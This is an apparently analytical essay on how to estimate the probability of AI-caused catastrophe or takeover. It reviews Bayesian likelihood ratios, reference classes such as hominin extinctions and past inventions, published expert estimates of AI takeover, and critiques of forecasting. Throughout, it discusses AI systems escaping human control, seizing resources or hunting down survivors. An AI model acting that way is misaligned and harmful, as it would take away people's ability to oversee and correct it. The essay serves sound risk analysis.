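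The last part of the account is competition. A developer who sees the danger might slow down, but would then risk losing to someone less careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company understands what superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could do but keeps racing towards it for fear that other companies would build it less responsibly (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Ord expects some developers to care mainly about profits or winning wars.

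An account with this many steps can fail at any of them, so some people, like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. We can also treat the steps as evidence and ask how surprising our situation would be if no catastrophe were coming.

### Multiplying the evidence

The account includes three facts: companies are close to building systems more capable than people, developers can't reliably set those systems' goals, and competition discourages them from slowing down. The usefulness of power explains why badly set goals are dangerous, but it isn't a fourth such fact, because power would be just as useful in a world where everything turned out well.

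Suppose each fact is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For example, developers might still be unable to set goals reliably in 90 percent of the worlds headed for catastrophe and in 18 percent of the safe ones. Together, the three facts multiply the odds of catastrophe by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the first fact raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the second to 2.4 percent and the third to 11 percent.

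A fact can appear in at most 100 percent of the worlds headed for catastrophe, so a ratio of 5 means it appears in at most 20 percent of the safe ones. Anyone who accepts the 11 percent figure, which relies on a combined ratio of 125, must also accept that at most one safe world in 125 has all three facts.

That is a strong claim, because things could turn out fine in several ways. Developers might fix the worst problems as they appear, or AI systems might work out how to align their successors. Until late in the process, such a world would look much like ours. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees hope in AI systems finding the solution, although he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

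### When the facts overlap

The multiplication also assumes that the three facts are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers in a race have less time to work out how to set an AI's goals, so a race makes that problem more likely to remain unsolved.

Suppose 1,000 worlds are headed for catastrophe and 1,000 are safe. Of the worlds headed for catastrophe, 900 have a race and 900 have the unsolved problem. Of the safe worlds, 180 have a race and 180 have the unsolved problem. Each fact on its own is therefore five times as common in the worlds headed for catastrophe as in the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.

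If the facts are independent within each group, both hold in 810 of the worlds headed for catastrophe and about 32 of the safe ones, a ratio of 25. But suppose haste is usually why the problem is unsolved in safe worlds, so that both facts hold in 108 of them. The ratio is then 810 to 108, or 7.5, and the two facts raise the probability from 0.1 percent to only 0.7 percent, instead of 2.4 percent.

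Satvik Beri, a data scientist who commented on Xu's post, thinks a major cause of overconfidence is that people add up many small pieces of evidence and forget that they are correlated. Xu had suggested that it may not be hard to find good evidence that a trader is in the top 1 percent, and another reader proposed a year of excellent returns as such evidence. Beri replied that markets can move in the same way for long periods, so a strategy that suits one year may be nothing special in the next. Twelve good months may all result from the same trend, in which case they shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

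The next table starts from 0.1 percent and shows the probability after all three facts. In the middle column, the second and third facts each add half as many bits as the first.

| Ratio for each fact alone | All independent | Second and third half new | Second and third add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.34% | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |

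People who worry about AI catastrophe have a good reply. Facts can also be stronger evidence together than separately, if they are dangerous only in combination. Badly set goals do little harm in a weak system, and a powerful system might be safe if its goals are right. Suppose we take the same two groups of 1,000 worlds but replace the race with very capable AI. If only ten safe worlds have both capable AI and badly set goals, the ratio is 810 to 10, or 81, and those two facts alone raise the probability to 7.5 percent.

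The causal account gives us reason to expect this pattern, since each factor it describes makes the others more dangerous. So we can't assume that dependence always weakens the case. Whether it does depends on how many safe worlds have the whole combination, which nobody can count.

### Can anyone defend the numbers?

The main objection to the whole calculation is that the ratios of 5 are opinions. Doctors know that certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with Marfan's syndrome because they have examined patients with and without the disease, but nobody has examined worlds with and without an AI catastrophe. In the table, three independent facts lead to a probability of 0.34 percent if each has a ratio of 1.5 and 50 percent if each has a ratio of 10. None of those ratios sounds extreme on its own, so people can easily choose the ones that lead to the answer they already had.

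The usual reply is that the optimists are guessing too. Someone who hears all three facts and stays at 0.1 percent is assuming that the facts have a combined ratio of about 1. This would mean that a world like ours is no more likely to end badly than one with no powerful AI, no alignment problem and no race. That is hard to believe, because AI can hardly cause a catastrophe if nobody builds capable AI. At least the first fact must therefore have a ratio above 1.

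We can put a rough limit on that ratio. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, an online discussion of Ord's estimate, quotes him as starting from the experts' view that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task had about a one in two chance of arriving within a century. For someone who believed that, about half of the safe worlds would contain such AI, so learning that it is close has a ratio of at most about 2. Multiplying that by two independent ratios of 5 gives a combined ratio of 50 and a probability of 4.8 percent. Someone who had expected such AI in only one safe world in 20 could claim a ratio of up to 20 for the same evidence.

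The reply works against anyone who refuses to update on the evidence at all, but it doesn't establish a likelihood ratio of 125. A ratio between 5 and 50 seems easier to defend, because the facts overlap so much and many safe worlds might look like ours. Someone who accepts the 0.1 percent prior would then put the probability between about 0.5 and 5 percent.

Ord calls the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book, but he argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids. He also thinks estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are closer than they appear, because it doesn't take much evidence to get from one to the other (a likelihood ratio of 11).

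### Who gives high estimates, and of what?

Prominent people have given estimates far above 0.1 percent, but for different outcomes over different periods. Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. If all of that risk comes from AI that outperforms humans, his estimate implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. The estimate includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, as a reader notes in the discussion of it, so his figure for extinction must be lower.

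Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. They also helped Bensinger and colleagues write *The Problem*, which concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *The Problem* gives no percentage or date for this and says governments could still prevent it. To compare its conclusion with the survival-based prior, we would also need the chance that someone builds superintelligence in this way. Gowers found the book better than he had expected, but he remains "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position.

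Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He had been asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but his phrase could also cover many other outcomes, and he gave no time frame.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, but Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

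Christiano published his statement on the same day. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and says most people could then die. He puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he was saying the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers race ahead without precautions.

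The last column of the next table shows the likelihood ratio needed to reach each figure if the 0.1 percent is spread evenly over the century.

| Who | Probability | Outcome | Period | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 111 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Unknown |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 1,100 |
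| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | About 4,200 |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | About 5,900 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | About 11,000 at 10% |

Ord and Hubinger both put the risk at roughly 10 percent, Ord over a century and Hubinger over a decade. The survival-based prior for a decade is only 0.01 percent, so Hubinger's estimate requires evidence ten times as strong as Ord's. The three facts, with a combined likelihood ratio of 125, would raise the probability from 0.01 percent to only 1.2 percent.

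Hubinger could reply that spreading AI risk evenly over the century makes no sense. If superintelligence arrives in the next ten years, most of the danger may come then, and evidence about timing could supply the missing factor of ten. Christiano's one-year figures depend on timing even more. Constantin reports that Christiano gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10 percent implies about a 30 percent chance of takeover once it exists, which isn't far from the one in five that Ord implies.

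These estimates are weak evidence by themselves. The people who gave them know one another's arguments, so their agreement counts for much less than the same number of independent judgements would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also notes that some commentators dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing by fear, when Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks. A commercial motive fits Coxon less well, since he had just resigned and was accusing the company of gambling with people's lives.

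The numbers are also less exact than they look. Axios observes that people inside an AI company may say 10 percent to mean that they are enormously uncertain about something unprecedented. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, has suggested a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote him putting the existential threat above 50 percent. Christiano's one-year figure rose from 4 percent to around 10 percent in about two months, multiplying the odds by 2.7, although he described the outcome differently each time. One reason he gave in November was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He had warned in September that his numbers were not "a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

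## The case for a different starting point, or for no number

Optimists and worried researchers who argue about the size of the likelihood ratio both start from humanity's survival record. Some critics reject that starting point. They either count other cases, such as past inventions or extinct animals, or deny that any figure is sound enough to guide a government.

### Counting other cases

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) looks for groups of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, and counts how often the events in each group ended in disaster. Five of the groups give a probability of human extinction within about fifty years. The last column of the table shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from each group's average to 10 percent.

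| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| Other threats to human survival | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 2,060 |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 155 |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 4.7 |

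The species row depends mainly on how unusual we think humans are. About half of all species of very large animals, and about two-thirds of the genera, died out soon after people arrived, but no other ape has done anything similar. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the damage among the eight living species of great ape, which reduces 50 percent to 6 percent, and among some 450 species of primate, which reduces it to 0.1 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom he quotes, makes the same point by noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

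Freitas-Groff also had to guess how fast an AI would act, because people took thousands of years to do their damage. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI moves no faster than a biological species, in which case fifty years is too short for it to do much. He gave the other half to the assumption that its impact depends on how much computing it has done, which would let it match everything humans did within fifty years.

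The other rows have more obvious weaknesses. Freitas-Groff expects the average for known threats, which include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, to be too low for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and an AI might be trying to do it. For existing AI systems, he had at most a few dozen deadly incidents to extrapolate from, and none of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. The 58.5 percent in the product row is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, which has little to do with extinction. He gave the most weight to the species class, then to the known threats, and much less to the rest.

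His combined range for AI-caused extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. Both averages use the same data and weights. The 4 percent is an ordinary weighted average, which the highest figures dominate. The 0.03 percent is a geometric mean of the odds, which in effect averages the orders of magnitude. If one class gives 0.01 percent and another gives 10 percent, the ordinary average is 5 percent and the geometric one is 0.33 percent.

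The odds implied by his two averages differ by a factor of about 120, slightly more than the likelihood ratio of 111 that separates 0.1 percent from 10 percent. An arbitrary choice between two kinds of average therefore matters as much as all the evidence the optimists demand. Setting aside the survival record does not always help the worried side, either. The lower of his averages is below 0.05 percent, which is about what a chance of 0.1 percent per century amounts to over fifty years.

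### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff asked separately what share of the resources now available to people AI might come to control. The answers ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. Such a shift in control has more historical precedent than extinction. No invention has killed everyone, but several have transformed society, and intelligent beings have repeatedly taken over a large share of the available resources. People use about half of the world's land. Governments and corporations, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence made up of many people, also control a great deal. Government spending in the United States, for example, is over 40 percent of the economy.

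*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses "control" loosely. When readers asked about the word in the online comments, the author explained that he meant how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. People might still be telling those systems what to do. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of our future.

Existential catastrophe includes permanently losing control while remaining alive, so its probability should lie between his figures for extinction and for control. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the survival record, because that record covers only extinction. Humanity could last another 200,000 years under permanent AI rule, and all of those years would count as survival.

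Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise supports an existential risk in the single digits or low double digits, in percentage terms. For extinction alone, only one reference class, the large animals that humans wiped out, gives a figure near 50 percent. He offers these priors as a starting point, and his own final estimates are higher.

### What twenty survived technologies show

The blogger Scott Alexander is more skeptical of the method. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander considered whether a low base rate could support Cowen's argument. Someone might point out that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0 percent. Alexander could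 reply that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis* and onwards, and wiped them out every time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent.

Users of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander argues that choosing one class over the other requires an argument, which Cowen had not given. Both counts are still worth checking because people use them seriously.

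Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to centuries, also works on inventions. If 20 dangerous technologies have appeared and none has killed everyone, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of doing so. That is about 4.5 percent, roughly 45 times the survival-based prior, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 would raise it to 10 percent. Freitas-Groff used a variant that gives more weight to very high and very low rates. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives 1/(2n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2), about half as much.

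| Dangerous inventions survived | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's variant | Highest risk per invention that leaves a 1% chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.46% |

Working back from his results suggests that he found about nine distinct kinds of threatening invention, or 81 if each invention counts separately. Both are far below the 998 needed for Laplace's rule to give a probability of 0.1 percent. An optimist could easily find 998 inventions, but only by including ones that nobody could have feared. Alexander makes this objection himself in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), where he observes that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is.

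The 4.5 percent is also weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from the rule and very little from history. The rule starts at 50 percent, as MacAskill complained, so a forecaster who had used it from the beginning would have given humanity a 1 in 21 chance of getting through the first 20. Freitas-Groff treats his own version as an upper bound because it ignores everything else we know, including how long humanity has lasted.

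If 20 technologies had each carried a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction, humanity would have had a 98 percent chance of surviving them all. At 1 percent each, the chance would have been 82 percent, and at 10 percent each, 12 percent. Survival is therefore 8 times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 10 percent, but only 1.2 times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. The history of technology counts against claims that dangerous inventions usually kill everyone, but it provides hardly any evidence for a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent, so optimists who favor the lower figure need other evidence for it.

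### Did smarter species wipe out their predecessors?

Fossil evidence casts doubt on Alexander's other count. van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, estimated when each species of hominin (humans and their extinct relatives) appeared and disappeared. According to the published fossil dates, *Homo habilis* and its supposed replacement, *Homo erectus*, coexisted for about 160,000 years. The overlap grows to around a million years once van Holstein and Foley allow for undiscovered fossils, so if *erectus* did wipe out *habilis*, it did so slowly.

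Van Holstein and Foley also tested whether hominin species died out faster when more species were alive to compete with one another. They found no such link across hominins as a whole, which fits a larger role for climate. Within the genus *Homo*, species died out more slowly when there were more of them, the reverse of the usual pattern in animals. This is an indirect test, because a single deadly competitor might not show up in a count of species. Van Holstein and Foley think competition helped drive the spread of *Homo*.

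*What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* (Shea, 2026) reports that the first appearance of *Homo sapiens* in a region tends to coincide with the last appearance of other hominins there, with exceptions such as the eastern Mediterranean. To find out whether this pattern began with the earliest members of our genus, Shea compared stone tools made in eastern Africa between 3.5 million and 800,000 years ago. The disappearance of *Australopithecus* and its heavy-jawed relative *Paranthropus* did not coincide with any major change in toolmaking. The pattern may therefore be peculiar to *Homo sapiens*.

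Even in the best-studied case, researchers disagree about the cause. The Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans arrived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* lists four kinds of explanation: small and fragile populations, a changing environment, competition, and absorption through interbreeding. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* favours the first. If interbreeding was the main cause, the Neanderthals are a poor model for extinction, since many people alive today carry some of their DNA.

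A reader suggested to Freitas-Groff that humans facing AI resemble Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* more than they resemble mammoths. He replied that he had looked into this class but left it out of the study because the figure was so uncertain. He guessed that perhaps one of about 18 *Homo* species, or some 6 percent, had died out because of ours. But most of those 18 died out before *Homo sapiens* existed. Van Holstein and Foley's data include four other *Homo* species that were still alive when ours appeared, all now extinct. The estimate can therefore range from 6 to 100 percent, depending on which species we count and which extinctions we attribute to *Homo sapiens*.

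Alexander's "always" is therefore wrong about causes, though close to right about who is left. The successor class deserves some weight because it involves the arrival of something more intelligent, which is what people fear about AI. But it can't supply a precise prior, and it leaves out an advantage humans have over every earlier species, the ability to design their successor.

### Why some critics want no number at all

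Freitas-Groff admits that there are many reference classes to choose from, but he still finds reference class tennis useful because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low figure. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the spread of figures as a reason to stop the exercise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability can't provide one unless a forecaster can explain it to a sceptic. They see only three ways to give such an explanation.

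One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. This works better the more closely those cases resemble the new one. It is excellent for coin tosses and good for car accidents, where choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent. It is less reliable for events like a country leaving the euro. It is far less reliable for AI extinction, they say, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

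Another way to choose a starting point is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. Astronomers can use the thousands of small impacts they have seen to work out how often large ones should occur, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

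That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses dressed up as numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". In one large tournament in 2022, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as large as low estimates from generalist forecasters, even though the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

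### Can a track record settle whom to trust?

We often trust a forecaster who can't explain a judgement but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good track record doesn't justify this trust when the events are rare. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, how many answers would we need to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher?

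The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up about one in 100. Even on those, the difference in score is tiny, much smaller than the effect of luck on all the other questions. The paper estimates that detecting it would take around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common method. It concludes that a habit of overstating rare risks is impossible to detect.

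That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are huge because most of the questions in the example aren't about rare events. Suppose we ask the second forecaster only about one-in-a-million events, and the forecaster gives 300 unrelated ones a 1 percent chance each. If those forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be less than a 5 percent chance that none did. A few hundred well-chosen questions would therefore expose the habit. They couldn't show whether someone who judges rare floods and bank failures well is any good at judging AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands on that point.

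They also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone torn between 0.01 and 1 percent therefore has good reason to lean towards 1 percent.

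Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low. They decline to examine those reasons because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions, and they place the burden of evidence on whoever proposes restrictions. This is a defensible rule for deciding when a government may interfere, but it gives us no reason to believe that the risk is low.

### Would an accurate number help?

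The economics writer Harford (2026) raises a different doubt in *The problem with P(doom)*, written after Hubinger's post in September. Harford quotes Hinton telling the BBC that a 10 percent chance was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The usual way to improve a vague forecast is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this doesn't help when the event is human extinction. Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks.

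But his main point is that even a correct forecast can fail to help. A large mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but its planners never thought seriously about what form that power would take, and much of it went into laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that learned the true probability of an AI catastrophe might still not know whether to worry about stolen models, careless companies or failures of alignment.

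One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that the probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do to prevent it. We can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. Two forecasters who give 2 and 20 percent may agree about the technology but expect different amounts of effort to control it.

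### In defence of rough numbers

Alexander replies in his 2024 essay that everyone already makes such judgements and that percentages state them clearly. Landing people on Pluto by 2050 and landing them in the Andromeda galaxy by then are both very unlikely, but a space agency needs to know that the second is far less likely. He denies that giving a number means claiming more knowledge than one has. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we would give the same figure for a coin we know is biased if we don't know which way. People who want to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask.

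Alexander adds that if we knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, we should say 50 percent, and that anyone who objects must know something. The first claim fails because somebody who knows nothing about the colour of a ball can't give 50 percent each to red, blue and green. Alexander himself rejects this kind of reasoning in his reply to Cowen, where he imagines an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. We could list 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that wouldn't make the danger 1 percent. Dividing the possibilities into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" is just as arbitrary. The second claim holds because people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies are harmless and that AI is unusual.

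People often act on guesses of this kind. No company goes bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure its rate of bankruptcy, but investors still judge the risk from its circumstances, and their judgment affects its share price. Doctors have to do something similar with unusual patients. But investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas someone who misstates the risk of extinction loses little, and a bet on extinction could never pay out.

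Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities. They object to governments using current estimates of AI extinction risk, and nothing in Alexander's essay shows that his are reliable enough for that. In 2023 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, and in 2024 he put the chance that it destroys all humans before 2100 at 20 percent. Those figures are clear statements of what he believed, but they are a poor basis for a law.

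### What happens to the 0.1 percent

Alexander uses the starship to argue against an optimist who accepts all this but would keep the low historical figure because nobody can put a number on the danger. He considers that position as one of three possible readings of Cowen's argument. We have no record of alien visits, and the fact that none has ever killed us would be little comfort as the ship came closer.

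Narayanan and Kapoor's objections count against the 0.1 percent too, since it is estimated from past cases. If the extinction of mammoths isn't evidence about whether anyone will lose control of AI, then neither is the survival of hunter-gatherers. Anyone who rejects a worried researcher's 10 percent because it lacks a sound reference class must also reject the survival-based prior, at least as an estimate of AI risk.

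Narayanan and Kapoor never endorse 0.1 percent, but they don't avoid numbers entirely. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would imply a limit near 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

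Without a number, the optimist can still argue from the burden of proof that governments shouldn't impose large costs on people for a danger nobody can demonstrate. But every decision assumes something about the size of the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cost 1 percent as much as a catastrophe and would halve the chance of one. The measure is worth taking if the chance without it is above 2 percent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, even if it refuses to discuss probabilities.

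Such a government only needs a view on whether the risk is above or below 2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust even this rough a calculation, because a catastrophe that killed billions would be so bad that a 1 percent risk could seem to justify halting AI development. They would prefer governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader accepted that test and asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high.

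## Whether past survival counts against AI catastrophe at all

Suppose optimists and worried researchers agree that humanity has faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per century so far. They can still disagree about what happens when AI surpasses people. On the constant-risk hypothesis, the chance stays at 0.1 percent per century whatever anyone builds. On the threshold hypothesis, it stays at 0.1 percent until the century in which AI surpasses people, when it rises to 20 percent.

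### Two hypotheses with the same past

If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5 percent. This chance is the same under both hypotheses, because they differ only about the risk in centuries with AI more capable than people, and there haven't been any. The survival record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's odds between the two hypotheses.

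Humanity's long survival does rule out a constant, high risk of extinction. If every century had carried a 20 percent risk, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 10^194. But people who worry about AI don't believe the risk was that high for hunter-gatherers.

Suppose a bridge has carried only cars for fifty years, and a 60-tonne lorry is about to cross it. One engineer thinks the bridge will hold any vehicle, and another thinks it will collapse under anything over 40 tonnes. Both would have expected the cars to cross safely, so those crossings can't show which of them is right.

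The two hypotheses fit the observed history equally well, which is a separate problem from survivorship bias. It remains even if Thomas is right that histories nobody could have observed don't distort estimates of risk.

The online essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* extends the point to new data. Measurements of an asteroid's path move everyone who accepts the same physics towards nearly the same probability of impact. But another year without an AI catastrophe leaves people's estimates about as far apart as before, because those who expect a catastrophe later and those who expect none both predicted that the year would pass without one.

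One reader objected that people who saw a Moon-sized meteor approaching their planet could be sure of disaster, even if no meteor had ever hit it. The essay's author agreed, but replied that everyone would accept the same account of how meteors do damage, whereas people disagree about how AI would do damage.

The record might still bear on AI indirectly. People lived through ice ages and at least one enormous eruption, which suggests that humans are hard to wipe out. An optimist could reasonably lower the 20 percent figure for that reason, though probably not by much, because an AI might deliberately hunt down survivors and natural disasters don't.

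### How much confidence the 0.1 percent needs

Since the record can't choose between the hypotheses, the overall risk depends on how much confidence someone had in each to begin with. Suppose AI will surpass people this century, and we give the constant-risk hypothesis 90 percent and the threshold hypothesis 10 percent. The chance of extinction this century is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

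Almost all of the total comes from the threshold hypothesis, which we consider unlikely. To keep the total below 1 percent, we would have to give that hypothesis a probability below about 4.5 percent. Keeping the total below 0.2 percent, twice the survival-based prior, would require a probability below about 0.5 percent.

The next table shows the total for other levels of confidence and other levels of risk.

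| Confidence in the threshold hypothesis | If superior AI brings a 5% risk | If it brings a 20% risk | If it brings a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 4.5% | 0.32% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 10% | 25% |

An optimist who stays near 0.1 percent is therefore almost certain that the old rate will continue or rise only slightly after AI surpasses people. The optimist may be right, but 2,000 centuries of survival can't justify that certainty.

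The 10 percent isn't a neutral default either. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay by a sceptic, objects to assuming that an event far larger than any on record must have at least a 1 or 5 percent chance. The sceptic thinks this habit explains why some people distrust every particular story about an AI catastrophe but still give catastrophe in general a few percent. Giving the threshold hypothesis 10 percent merely because that sounds modest is the same mistake.

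### An estimate is only as safe as its argument

The mixture is an example of a more general rule about very low estimates of risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is:

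P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the true risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. Allowing for flaws raises the estimate even if a flaw is just as likely to mean that the risk is lower, because the estimate can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by far more.

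Ord and his co-authors tested the idea on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York State would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, far greater than the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case from the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that a black hole made there would cause a disaster, and no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

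The collider analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival and ignored survivorship bias. Two researchers noticed this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless.

Physicists had a better reason to be confident that colliders were safe than anyone has about AI. High-energy particles from space have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often harder than any collider could manage, without destroying them. Roughly the same experiment had therefore already happened many times, whereas humans have never lived alongside machines more capable than they are. On the risk from black holes, physicists could also add further arguments, each covering the possibility that an earlier one was wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend this because independent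 arguments are unlikely to fail together.

For AI, A is the claim that the old extinction rate still applies once AI surpasses people. If A is 90 percent likely to be true, and the risk is 20 percent when A is false, the formula again gives a total risk of 2.09 percent.

But pointing out that all arguments can be wrong isn't enough, because the effect on the estimate depends on how likely the error is and how low the estimate was to begin with. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. If that were the chance that the old rate no longer applied, and the risk in that case were 20 percent, the total would rise only from 0.1 percent to between 0.12 and 0.3 percent. Grilo's estimate from past wars, about one in a billion per century, is much more sensitive to this kind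 of error. A 1 percent chance that the old rate no longer applied, with the same 20 percent risk, would multiply it by about two million.

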